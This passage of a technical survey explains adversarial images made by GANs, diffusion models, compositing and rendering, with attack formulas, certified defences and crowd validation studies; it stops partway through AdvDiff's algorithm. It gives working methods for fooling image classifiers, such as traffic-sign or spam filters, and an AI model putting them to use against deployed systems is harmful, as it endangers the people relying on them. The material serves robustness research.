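# Adversarial images made by generative models, compositing and 3D rendering

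## What an adversarial image is when there is no original

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial image is a picture that the classifier gets wrong and people get right, usually because somebody made or picked it for that purpose. Since 2013, most research on such images has started from an original photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changed its pixels by amounts too small to notice. An attacker can instead generate a new picture, paste one together from parts of others or render one from a 3D scene, and keep whichever pictures the classifier mislabels. The usual definition of an attack, way of scoring it and guarantees against it all refer to an original, so each needs restating when there isn't one.

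### Small changes to a photograph

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour value of each pixel, often scaled to run from 0 to 1. It computes a confidence for every class, and these confidences add up to 1. Its output $f(x)$ is the class with the highest confidence. Two image collections appear often in this literature. ImageNet's standard version contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and MNIST contains small handwritten digits in ten.

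Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its weights $\theta$, so as to lower a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, which is high when the correct class $y$ gets little confidence. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture so as to raise the loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the picture, the norm $\|\delta\|$ measures its size and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that size. Under the max norm, the most common choice, no single value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Other papers use the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, or count how many values have changed.

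Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step approximate solution for the max norm:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows, for each value in the picture, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. Taking the gradient's sign keeps only that direction, and every value then moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. On ImageNet, a step of $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time.

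They argue that such a small change is enough because classifiers behave almost linearly. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For an image with 150,000 values and weights of average size 0.01, the shift is about 10, though no single value has changed visibly. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the method gives up strength for speed. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and keep the total change within $\varepsilon$. The best known is projected gradient descent (PGD).

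### Two definitions

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined the attack with an original and the attack without one side by side. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label that people give to $x$ (its true label), and $\mathcal{T}$ a set of test images inside $\mathcal{O}$. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are

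$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : \exists\, x' \in \mathcal{T},\ \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon,\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

and the unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

An image in $\mathcal{A}_p$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of a test image that the classifier labels correctly. The two images have the same true label, but the classifier labels them differently. The only requirement for $\mathcal{A}_u$ is that the classifier gives the image a label that people would call wrong. The definition of $\mathcal{A}_p$ also includes this condition, $o(x) \ne f(x)$, so every image in $\mathcal{A}_p$ is also in $\mathcal{A}_u$.

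The reverse does not hold. For example, an attacker can put graffiti or stickers on an existing stop sign, but can also manufacture a new one, in a different font and a smaller size, that drivers still read as a stop sign. A picture of the new sign may not be close, pixel for pixel, to any test photograph. If it isn't, and the classifier misclassifies it, the picture belongs only to $\mathcal{A}_u$.

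Even for altered photographs, the norm is a crude way to limit how noticeable a change is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most pictures, is a large change by any of the usual norms. They also looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Email spammers, in contrast, already draw image attachments from scratch to get past filters.

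Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Song and colleagues' set $\mathcal{A}_u$ does not require intent, so it also includes any clear holiday photo that the classifier happens to misclassify.

### What goes missing with the original

Under the first definition, researchers rarely ask anyone to look at the altered picture. It differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from $x'$, which somebody has already labelled, so researchers assume that the label still applies.

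A new picture has no such neighbour. Suppose an attacker asks a generator for a handwritten 0 and the classifier labels it a 6. The classifier may be wrong, or the generator may have drawn something with a tail, in which case 6 is the better label. A search that rewards disagreement between the requested label and the classifier's label will collect both kinds of image, and it may well favour the bad drawings, since a badly drawn 0 is easily classified as a 6. So people have to check the labels. Song and colleagues paid crowd workers to do this, and a contest launched in the same year tried to set rules for such judgements.

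The success rate also depends on how a paper counts this check. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 pictures, the classifier gives 900 of them a label other than the intended one, and people confirm the intended label on 700 of those 900. One paper might report an attack success rate of 90%, and another 78% (700 of 900). The validated success rate, which counts confirmed errors among all attempts, is 70%.

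### Three ways of making the picture

Generation, compositing and rendering look like different trades, but the attacker's problem is the same in each. Let $G$ be any process that makes an image and $u$ the inputs to it. For an intended label $y$, the attacker looks for

$$u \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(u)) \ne y \quad \text{and} \quad o(G(u)) = y.$$

This is the untargeted version. In a targeted attack, the classifier must give one particular wrong answer. Song and colleagues state the problem for generators, but they observe that it also covers the older attack. If the "generator" just returns a stored test image plus a little adjustable noise, the result is close to the gradient methods above.

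A computer can check the first condition as often as needed. The second is a human judgement, which is too slow to get at every step of a search, so each method uses a substitute for it.

| Method | Inputs the attacker chooses | Why the true label should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | A small change to each pixel value | The picture stays close to a labelled one |
| Generation | A latent code, with a class or a written description | The generator has learned to draw that class |
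| Compositing | The parts, their place and size, the background | The main object comes from a picture with a known label |
| Rendering | Shape, texture, pose, light, camera | The 3D model depicts a known object |

All of these substitutes can fail. Generators sometimes draw badly, a pasted object can cover the one that matters, and a camera can show a bus from an angle that makes it unrecognisable.

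Compositing means cutting out parts of images, scaling them, placing them and blending the edges. Many of the choices are discrete, such as which background to use, so an attacker can try combinations and check the model's output for each.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a latent code $z$, a list of random numbers, into an image $g(z)$. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones. (The "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.) In a variant called the auxiliary classifier GAN, the generator also receives a class label $y$, and an additional classifier penalises images that do not match it. Since $g$ is a neural network, an attacker who can compute the gradient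 of the target classifier's loss with respect to the pixels can backpropagate it through $g$ to $z$ and adjust the code instead of the pixels.

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. During training a fixed procedure mixes more and more random noise into real images, and a network learns to estimate the noise in each noisy version $x_t$. To generate, one starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. Guidance bends this path towards a wanted class, as Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, set out in a compact account:

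$$\nabla \log \bar p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \omega\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

The first term on the right points towards realistic images and comes from the noise estimate. The second points towards images of class $y$, and $\omega$ sets its weight. The second term can come from a separate classifier, or from comparing the model's own noise estimates with and without the label. An attacker can add another term, from the target classifier, that points towards images it misclassifies. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), separates attacks that exploit the diffusion model's gradients from attacks that only collect its finished pictures.

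A renderer computes an image from a description of a scene. For each pixel it works out which surface the camera sees there and how much light of each colour arrives from it. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RenderBender*, sort what an attacker can vary into geometry, texture, position and pose, illumination, and the properties of the camera or other sensor; in the work they surveyed, texture is the usual choice (15 papers) and lighting a rare one (2). If the renderer is differentiable, the chain rule links the classifier's loss to the scene. For an object whose surface is a mesh of flat faces with corner positions $v$, the gradient is a product of three parts:

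$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial v}$$

where $L$ is the loss for the wrong label that the attacker wants, $x$ the image and $d$ the directions in which the faces point. Read from left to right, the parts say how the loss depends on the image, how the image depends on the faces' directions, and how those depend on the corners. The attacker moves the corners a small step against this gradient, which lowers $L$, and renders the scene again. Game engines usually offer no such derivatives, and with them an attacker has to vary the scene and watch what the classifier answers.

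### Access, training and proof

Computing these gradients requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the target classifier's internals. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images to the classifier and see its outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. In that case the attacker can use transfer, which means building the image against another classifier and relying on the target to make the same mistake.

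The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacks made against it. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the ordinary loss with the loss on the attacked image:

$$\tilde J = \tfrac{1}{2}\, J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, J\big(\theta,\ x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\ y\big)$$

On MNIST, adversarial training cut the error rate on gradient-sign images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network still misclassified 19.6% of the images made against the ordinary network, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made against the adversarially trained one. The formula uses the same label $y$ for the original image and the altered one, so, as the paper remarks, a rule that copies labels from nearby points replaces the human labeller. A defender who wants to train on pictures made from scratch has no nearby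 point to copy from, and must pay for labels or trust the process that made the pictures to supply them.

Adversarial training comes with no proof, and defences without one have a poor record: Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposals that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. A certified defence supplies a proof, for a particular image $x'$ with true label $y$, that

$$f(x) = y \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon.$$

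A certificate covers every attack within the limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only for one image, one norm and one $\varepsilon$. A certified defence therefore reports the share of a given set of images for which the proof succeeds. A newly generated image of a 0 will generally lie outside all the certified neighbourhoods, so misclassifying it does not contradict any certificate. Song and colleagues say that their own attack on certified classifiers does not break the defence, because it uses a different threat model.

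### Fooling images and natural errors

$\mathcal{A}_u$ contains only pictures that people can label. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made pictures that people can't label and called them fooling images. Their evolutionary algorithm kept, for each class, the picture that the classifier had assigned to that class with the highest confidence so far. It repeatedly altered a randomly chosen picture from this set, and the result replaced the kept picture for any class where it scored higher. Some pictures evolved pixel by pixel and looked like television static. Others came from a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which gives regular patterns. Against a digit classifier, median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations. Against an ImageNet classifier, it was only 21.59% for the static after 20,000 generations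 and 88.11% for the patterns after 5,000. People who weren't told the class would not name it from these pictures, so $o(x)$ has no value and neither definition applies.

The line between an adversarial image and a correctly labelled one is not always clear. The evolved "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and a viewer who knows the label can often see why the model chose it. Asking viewers whether a named class fits an image will therefore be a more lenient label check than asking them which class they see.

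Ordinary mistakes on ordinary photographs lie on the other side of $\mathcal{A}_u$. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of them, unaltered, in a test set called ImageNet-A. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and discarded a photograph if either of two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got it right on any of ten crops or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then picked clear pictures from the rest by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 survived the filter and 80 entered the set. DenseNet-121, a network that was not used in the filtering, scored about 2%, whereas ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal photographs of the same classes. They estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%, but this was for their own graduate students, who had memorised the classes.

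The 2% shows that different networks share weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often classifiers fail in daily use, because the images were selected because classifiers failed on them. Many of the errors have a recognisable cause, such as a background that often appears with a class, like snow with shovels or wood with nails.

Definitions differ on whether such photographs also count as perturbation-based examples. Collins and colleagues include them, because their definition does not require a correctly classified original and allows a change of size zero. Under Song and colleagues' definition, a misclassified photograph belongs to $\mathcal{A}_p$ only if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of a test image that the classifier gets right.

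Either way, whether an image is adversarial depends on the classifier. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.4% accuracy on ImageNet-A for one of its models, which classifies by matching a picture to written class names. In the same comparison, a small conventional model scored 27.8% and a larger one 72.4%. Most of the photographs that DenseNet-121 misclassified are therefore no longer adversarial for the two higher-scoring models, even though the photographs are unchanged.

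## A GAN searched for digits and faces that robust classifiers misread

Hendrycks and colleagues had to sift through huge numbers of photographs to find ones that classifiers misread. An attacker with a generator can instead adjust the latent code until the classifier misreads the resulting image. Song and colleagues did this in 2018 with a GAN that generated digits and faces. They attacked robust classifiers, which are trained to withstand perturbations, including two that came with certificates of robustness. The networks were small, so the results show what the defences of 2017 and 2018 missed but don't measure any current classifier.

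### The generator and the search

The study used three datasets: MNIST, SVHN (colour photographs of house-number digits from Google Street View) and CelebA (about 200,000 celebrity faces, which the team sorted into female and male). The team did not use richer datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and truck, because crowd workers would find those labels more ambiguous.

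For each dataset they trained an auxiliary classifier GAN, whose auxiliary classifier $c$ learns the classes from the real, labelled images. Write $g(z,y)$ for the image that the generator makes from a latent code $z$ and a label $y$, and $d$ for the discriminator's score of how real an image looks. In simplified form, the generator's loss is

$$-\,d(g(z,y)) \;-\; \log c(y \mid g(z,y)),$$

where $c(y \mid x)$ is the auxiliary classifier's confidence that $x$ belongs to class $y$. The loss falls when the picture looks real and when the auxiliary classifier recognises the requested class. The GAN learned from all the images in each dataset, including the test images, since an attacker can be expected to have plenty of pictures. The target classifiers learned from the training images only.

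After training, the GAN stays fixed and the attacker searches over $z$. The attacker draws a random starting code $z^0$, picks an intended class $y_s$ and a wrong class $y_t$, and lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$$

by gradient steps. The three terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z,y_s)), \quad \mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\, 0\}, \quad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_s \mid g(z,y_s)).$$

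Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the target classifier's confidence in class $y$, and $k$ is the length of the code. $\mathcal{L}_0$ rewards codes whose picture the target assigns to the wrong class. $\mathcal{L}_1$ keeps the code near its random starting point. Without it, the search might produce the same picture of each class every time. $\mathcal{L}_2$ protects the label by penalising pictures that the auxiliary classifier $c$ does not assign to the intended class. The hope was that $c$ and $f$ would make largely unrelated mistakes, so that $c$ would still correctly classify a picture that $f$ gets wrong.

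A second version of the attack also adds a little adjustable noise to the generated image, making it $g(z,y_s) + \varepsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau)$, where $\tau$ has one entry per pixel value. Since $\tanh$ stays between $-1$ and $1$, the noise changes no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}$. The search adjusts $z$ and $\tau$ together.

### One digit, from random code to verdict

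The attack on the certified classifiers was untargeted, so $\mathcal{L}_0$ falls as the classifier's confidence rises in whichever wrong class is currently most likely. When the generator draws a 0 from the random code $z$, the classifier usually classifies it as a 0, with a little confidence left for, say, 7. The gradient of that small confidence passes back through the pixels and the generator to $z$, and the attack adjusts each entry of $z$ accordingly. The entries start as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and each can move by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ without penalty. With $\lambda_1 = 100$, moving every entry by 0.2 adds 10 to the loss, about as much as $\mathcal{L}_0$ adds when the classifier gives the wrong class a confidence of 0.005%.

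After 100 steps, the program checks the classifier's answer. If the answer is still 0, the program discards the code and draws a new one. If the answer is wrong, it sends the picture to the crowd workers. In one published sample, a certified classifier read a 7 and the workers read a 0, which counts as a success. Another picture, which the generator made when asked for a 0, fooled the second certified classifier but counts as a failure because the workers did not see a 0 in it.

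Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$, the weight on the third loss term, to zero in every MNIST attack and used the auxiliary classifier only in the searches on SVHN and CelebA. The labels of the digits in their best-known results therefore depended on the generator having learned to draw the requested class and on the code not having moved far.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each picture, and the majority vote became its true label. Workers saw ten pictures at a time. For each one, they chose a button for its class, or "N/A" if it looked illegitimate or fitted no class. On real MNIST images, the majority vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time. The generated pictures were harder to label, and all five workers agreed on only about half of them.

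### Two certificates that nobody broke

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, built the first of the two certified classifiers, a network with one hidden layer. Let $s(x)$ be the score of some wrong class minus the score of the right one, so that the classifier errs when $s(x)$ is positive. For every $x$ within $\varepsilon$ of a test image $x'$,

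$$s(x) \;\le\; s(x') + \varepsilon \max_{\|\tilde x - x'\| \le \varepsilon} \|\nabla s(\tilde x)\|_1 .$$

The right-hand side is the score at the test image plus the most the score could rise if the slope everywhere matched the steepest slope nearby. Computing that maximum exactly is intractable, so the proof uses a somewhat larger number that a computer can find. If the total is still negative for every wrong class, no change within $\varepsilon$ can flip the answer on $x'$. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the proof guarantees that no attack can push the error on the MNIST test set above 35%. The error without an attack is 4.2%.

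Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, extended such proofs to deeper networks. They replaced the exact response of each unit with a few looser linear inequalities. These define a simple region that contains every output an attacker could produce within $\varepsilon$, and possibly some that no attacker could. If even the worst point in this region gives the right answer, no attack within $\varepsilon$ can cause an error. They proved that the test error under such attacks was at most 5.8%, again for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

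Song and colleagues made 1,000 pictures of each digit against each classifier, without added noise. The workers confirmed the intended digit for 86.6% of the pictures made against the first classifier and 88.8% of those made against the second. For two separate reasons, these rates do not show that the attack exceeded the caps of 35.0% and 5.8% listed beside them in the published results.

First, generated digits lie outside the certified neighbourhoods. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) measured such distances for a similar GAN in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. They took ten generated digits that resembled the training images and looked for the nearest training image to each. The closest match they found still differed by 0.838 at some pixel, more than eight times the certified limit.

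The second reason is that the percentages count different things. The cap limits the share of all test images that an attacker can get misclassified. The GAN figures cover only pictures that the classifier misclassified, because the program discarded the rest, and give the share whose label people confirmed. They measure how well the attack preserves the label, not how often a random starting code leads to a wrong answer. If only one start in ten did so and the workers confirmed 86.6% of the resulting pictures, the published rate would be 86.6%, but the validated success rate over all starts would be 8.7%. The published figure therefore cannot show how hard the classifier was to fool, though this may not matter to attackers who can restart as often as they like.

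The generated images kept their intended labels more reliably for some digits than for others. Workers confirmed 96.8% of the 8s made against the first classifier but only 48.3% of the 1s. Against the second classifier, they confirmed 57.3% of the 1s. So about half of the apparent errors on 1s came from images that didn't look like 1s, possibly because a 1 is a single stroke and can't vary much before it becomes something else. Leaving out the 1s would raise the average confirmation rates to about 91% and 92%.

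An attacker could also fool these classifiers with larger perturbations, and Song and colleagues compared the two methods. With $\varepsilon$ raised to 0.31 for the first classifier and 0.2 for the second, PGD succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time. They then showed workers an adversarial image beside a real MNIST digit and asked which one was synthetic. Workers picked out the heavily perturbed digits 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the GAN's digits 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The GAN's digits were harder to spot, but workers still identified most of them. This matters for the formal definition, which admits only images that look realistic to people. Dunn and colleagues relaxed it to accept any image with a recognisable class, which fits these results better.

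### Adversarially trained targets and the effect of noise

At the time, adversarial training often resisted actual attacks better than the certified methods did, and it worked on larger datasets. Song and colleagues therefore also attacked three adversarially trained networks, this time with targeted attacks. They made 100 pictures for every pair of source class and target class.

| Target classifier | PGD success | GAN pictures with confirmed label, no noise | With noise | Noise limit |
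|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network trained by Madry and colleagues | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 0.3 |
| ResNet on SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% | 0.03 |
| ResNet on CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% | 0.03 |

The PGD column shows how well each network withstood the attack it had trained against. It isn't a baseline for the other columns, because the PGD attacks were untargeted and limited in size, and their rates count every test image. The SVHN network was not very robust even against PGD, so fooling it proves less.

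Noise made images more likely to keep their labels on SVHN, less likely to on CelebA, and made no difference on MNIST. Noise is supposed to preserve the label because it is small, but the MNIST limit of 0.3 is almost exactly the perturbation size (0.31) at which PGD's digits looked obviously altered in the same study.

### Mistakes that belong to one network

If these pictures exploit a weakness common to digit classifiers, they should fool other networks too. To test this, Song and colleagues ran other classifiers on the pictures with confirmed labels that had been made against the adversarially trained MNIST network. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

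| Other classifier | Real test images | GAN pictures | GAN pictures with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Certified, one hidden layer | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Certified, deeper | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Without noise, the three uncertified networks still read more than 92% of the pictures correctly. Their error rates rose about tenfold, from below 1% to between 5% and 7%, so the pictures are harder than ordinary digits, but most of them fool only the network they were made for. Even a network with the same architecture, trained in the ordinary way, read 95.1% of them correctly. In contrast, almost all of the photographs in ImageNet-A also fooled a network that was not used to select them. A gradient search can exploit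 any quirk of the one network it differentiates, whereas a filter can only select existing photographs, and many of those it selects are also hard for other networks.

The auxiliary classifier term cannot explain the weak transfer, because it was switched off for MNIST. When switched on, the term rewards pictures on which two networks disagree, so it will steer the search away from mistakes they share, and so away from pictures that transfer.

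The two certified classifiers did worse, and adding noise made transfer stronger in four of the five cases. The claim that such pictures also threaten classifiers the attacker cannot inspect is based on the largest drop, from 98.2% to 63.0%, which required noise of up to 0.3 per pixel. The results for clean GAN pictures suggest that an attacker without access to the target would mostly have failed against an uncertified network.

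Dunn and colleagues later found that transfer between six MNIST classifiers was just as uneven. The second network misread between 1.3% and 67.8% of the pictures made against the first, depending on the pair. Most of the high values came from one certified network, which misread about half or more of the pictures whichever network they were made against. No one had checked the labels of these pictures, so some of the "errors" will be badly drawn digits. Dunn and colleagues suspect that transfer depends more on the networks than on the method of attack.

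### Why such pictures should exist at all

Song and colleagues adapt the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues had given for perturbations. Treat the generator and the classifier as a single function from the latent code to a score, and suppose that this function is nearly linear:

$$s(g(z,y)) \approx w^{\top} z + b .$$

The same sign step, applied to the code instead of the pixels, shifts the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which can be enough to change the answer. But latent codes are short. Dunn and colleagues used 128 entries for pictures with 784 pixels, so for the same $\varepsilon$, the weights must be larger on average to shift the score as much as in the pixel version.

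The argument also assumes an ideal generator, one that produces a legitimate picture of class $y$ from every code. Under that assumption, any disagreement is the classifier's error. Real generators were far from this ideal, as the 1s show.

An appendix gives a second argument, which covers imperfect generators. It starts from a random matrix with independent, bounded entries and derives an upper limit on how much the outputs can change, on average, when each input moves by at most $\varepsilon$. The limit rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, and a classifier the reverse, so if a small step in $z$ makes the two disagree, the classifier is more likely than the generator to have changed abruptly. The appendix acknowledges that this is unproven for non-linear networks. The argument also assumes independence, but neighbouring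 pixels in a generated picture do not vary independently. The correct label can change even when the average change per pixel is low, because one extra stroke turns a 1 into a 7 and leaves most of the picture unchanged. Finally, an upper limit on the classifier's change doesn't show that its outputs actually change by close to that amount.

More broadly, they attribute the errors to covariate shift, since standard training offers no guarantees about images drawn from a different distribution than the training set. This explanation applies to both perturbed and generated images, but it doesn't predict which generated images a classifier will misread.

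### Other ways to keep the label

The idea of searching a GAN's latent space was slightly older. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, started from a real image. They trained an extra network, the inverter, to recover a latent code $z'$ from an image $x$, and then looked for the nearest code that changes the classifier's answer:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - z'\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(g(\tilde z)) \ne f(x).$$

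They tried random codes close to $z'$, 5,000 at a time, and widened the range until the classifier gave one of the generated pictures a different label. This needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on random forests, which have no gradients. The changes it finds are often easy to describe. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made one digit network label it a 3. Sharpening a roof changed the label from "church" to "tower" in a classifier that was only 71.3% accurate even without such changes.

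The search ends when the classifier's answer changes, but that change is an error only if the image's true label has stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues assume that the label stays the same for small moves, and they note that larger moves sometimes produced a different class. More accurate classifiers require larger moves, with an average distance of 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 98.71%. If a classifier never erred, the search could end only at a picture of a different digit. In their pilot study, on 20 digits, people were asked whether the pictures looked handwritten (88% yes for the forest, 71% for the network) and which was closer to the original, but not whether the label had changed. The distances are more useful for ranking classifiers, and across 80 networks they rose with test accuracy.

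Dunn and colleagues changed the generator itself. They took a trained GAN and continued its training with an additional loss, which for an untargeted attack is

$$f_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x),$$

the target's score for the requested class minus its highest score for any other. Adding this loss from the start ruined the training, because the gradient for realism and the gradient for fooling the target came to point in nearly opposite directions. So they trained for realism first and afterwards applied the combined loss at only one step in ten. Against Wong and Kolter's classifier, workers confirmed the label of 80% of the misclassified pictures. The same generator without the extra training produced far fewer misclassified pictures, and people confirmed only 66% of those. In other words, a third of the errors that one finds by simply sampling from a GAN belong to the GAN.

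Once trained, this generator makes an attack in a single pass, which is claimed to be 400 to 2,000 times faster than the latent search. That figure leaves out the extra training, which took 45,000 iterations on MNIST. More importantly, the generator can adapt again after the target has been retrained on its pictures, whereas Song and colleagues' fixed GAN soon stops finding new errors. On ImageNet, a large GAN called BigGAN, trained with the same method, fooled its target with more than 99% of its pictures after 40 training steps, but this rate is based only on the classifier's answers. In the targeted attacks, an automatic score of image quality typically fell from 70 to 12, so the pictures may no longer show the class the GAN was asked to draw.

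Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, kept the generator fixed and chose one with better controls. StyleGAN converts its latent code into style variables $a$, which act on each layer, and takes separate noise inputs $\eta$ for fine detail. In a StyleGAN that draws bedrooms, the styles of the first layers set the camera's viewpoint, those of the middle layers the furniture, and those of the last layers colours and materials. The attack applies the gradient-sign step to these variables,

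$$a \leftarrow a - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_a J(\theta, g(a,\eta), t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the wrong class and $\alpha$ the step size. A similar rule updates $\eta$. On average between 4 and 9 steps were enough, and the attack stopped as soon as the classifier was fooled.

Here the images almost always kept their intended label. For 4,800 pictures of scenes, cars and cats, the majority vote of three workers matched the intended class 99.7% of the time when the attack changed the noise and 98.7% when it changed the style. Stopping early surely helps, and so does the choice of classes, since there are fewer ambiguous images between a bedroom and a church than between a 1 and a 7. The study also covered female and male faces but reports no such votes for them. The attack sometimes removed a man's beard or made a woman's face more masculine, which altered the features people would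 use to assign the label.

Poursaeed and colleagues criticise the 2018 attack, arguing that small steps in an ordinary latent code can change a picture drastically and that requiring two classifiers to disagree lowers picture quality. The poor 1s fit the first complaint, but the second can't apply to the MNIST results, because the auxiliary classifier was off for those. They also claim to have broken a certified defence, randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies the answer within a certain straight-line distance. Accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% on noise-based attacks and 21.7% on style-based ones. The claim is weaker than it sounds because, as with the digits, the certificates don't cover these pictures. It is also unclear whether the clean images were photographs or unaltered StyleGAN pictures. If they were photographs, some of the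 drop may come from the switch to generated images.

In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025), Nesmachnow and Toutouh evolved latent codes by selection, crossover and mutation, without gradients. They report success rates of up to 35% on MNIST and 75% on CIFAR-10, as shares of all the pictures the search produced. The 35% can't be compared with the 88.8% from 2018, which left out every picture the classifier got right. They state that all the pictures, several million of them, were of high quality and that people could classify them correctly, but they report no crowd study. A crowd study would matter here because their more successful fitness function partly rewards a near-tie between the classifier's two most likely answers. A drawing halfway between a 3 and a 9 would score well, and people might not agree on its label either.

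## Diffusion models steered towards a classifier's mistakes

On ImageNet, GAN attacks tended to degrade the images they altered. Diffusion models generate ImageNet classes better, and since 2023 they have become the usual generator for this kind of attack. AdvDiff and NatADiff both use gradients from the target classifier to steer the image towards a wrong class during denoising. NatADiff was developed in response to the objection that AdvDiff's steering may only add an ordinary small perturbation to a generated image.

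### AdvDiff's push at every step

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, took a finished diffusion model that draws a requested class $y$ and left its weights alone. After each denoising step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, AdvDiff moves the result towards a wrong class $\tilde y$:

$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \log f(\tilde y \mid x_{t-1})$$

Here $f(\tilde y \mid x)$ is the target classifier's confidence in the wrong class, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise that the sampler adds at that step, and $s$ is a scale that the attacker sets.

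The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Without an attack, the sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$. If the classifier must also answer $\tilde y$, the probability becomes proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right) f(\tilde y \mid x_{t-1}).$$

The logarithm of the second factor is roughly linear near $\mu$. Multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a linear function only moves its centre, in this case by $\sigma_t^2 \nabla \log f(\tilde y \mid \mu)$. Dai and colleagues evaluate the gradient at $x_{t-1}$, which lies close to $\mu$, and multiply it by $s$. This is the standard derivation of classifier guidance, with a wrong class in place of the right one.

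AdvDiff also changes the starting noise. Once a run has produced a finished picture $x_0$, the attacker computes the gradient there and adds it to the noise $x_T$ from which the run began:

$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + \bar\sigma_T^2\, a\, \nabla_{x_0} \log f(\tilde y \mid x_0)$$

where $\bar\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of all the noise together and $a$ is another scale. This gradient reflects the classifier's answer on a finished picture, whereas the gradients inside the run come from half-finished ones. The justification is weaker than for the step-by-step push, because it uses a straight-line approximation around $x_0$, and $x_T$ is almost pure noise and nowhere near $x_0$.

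The whole algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw random noise $x_T$ and choose $y$ and $\tilde y$.
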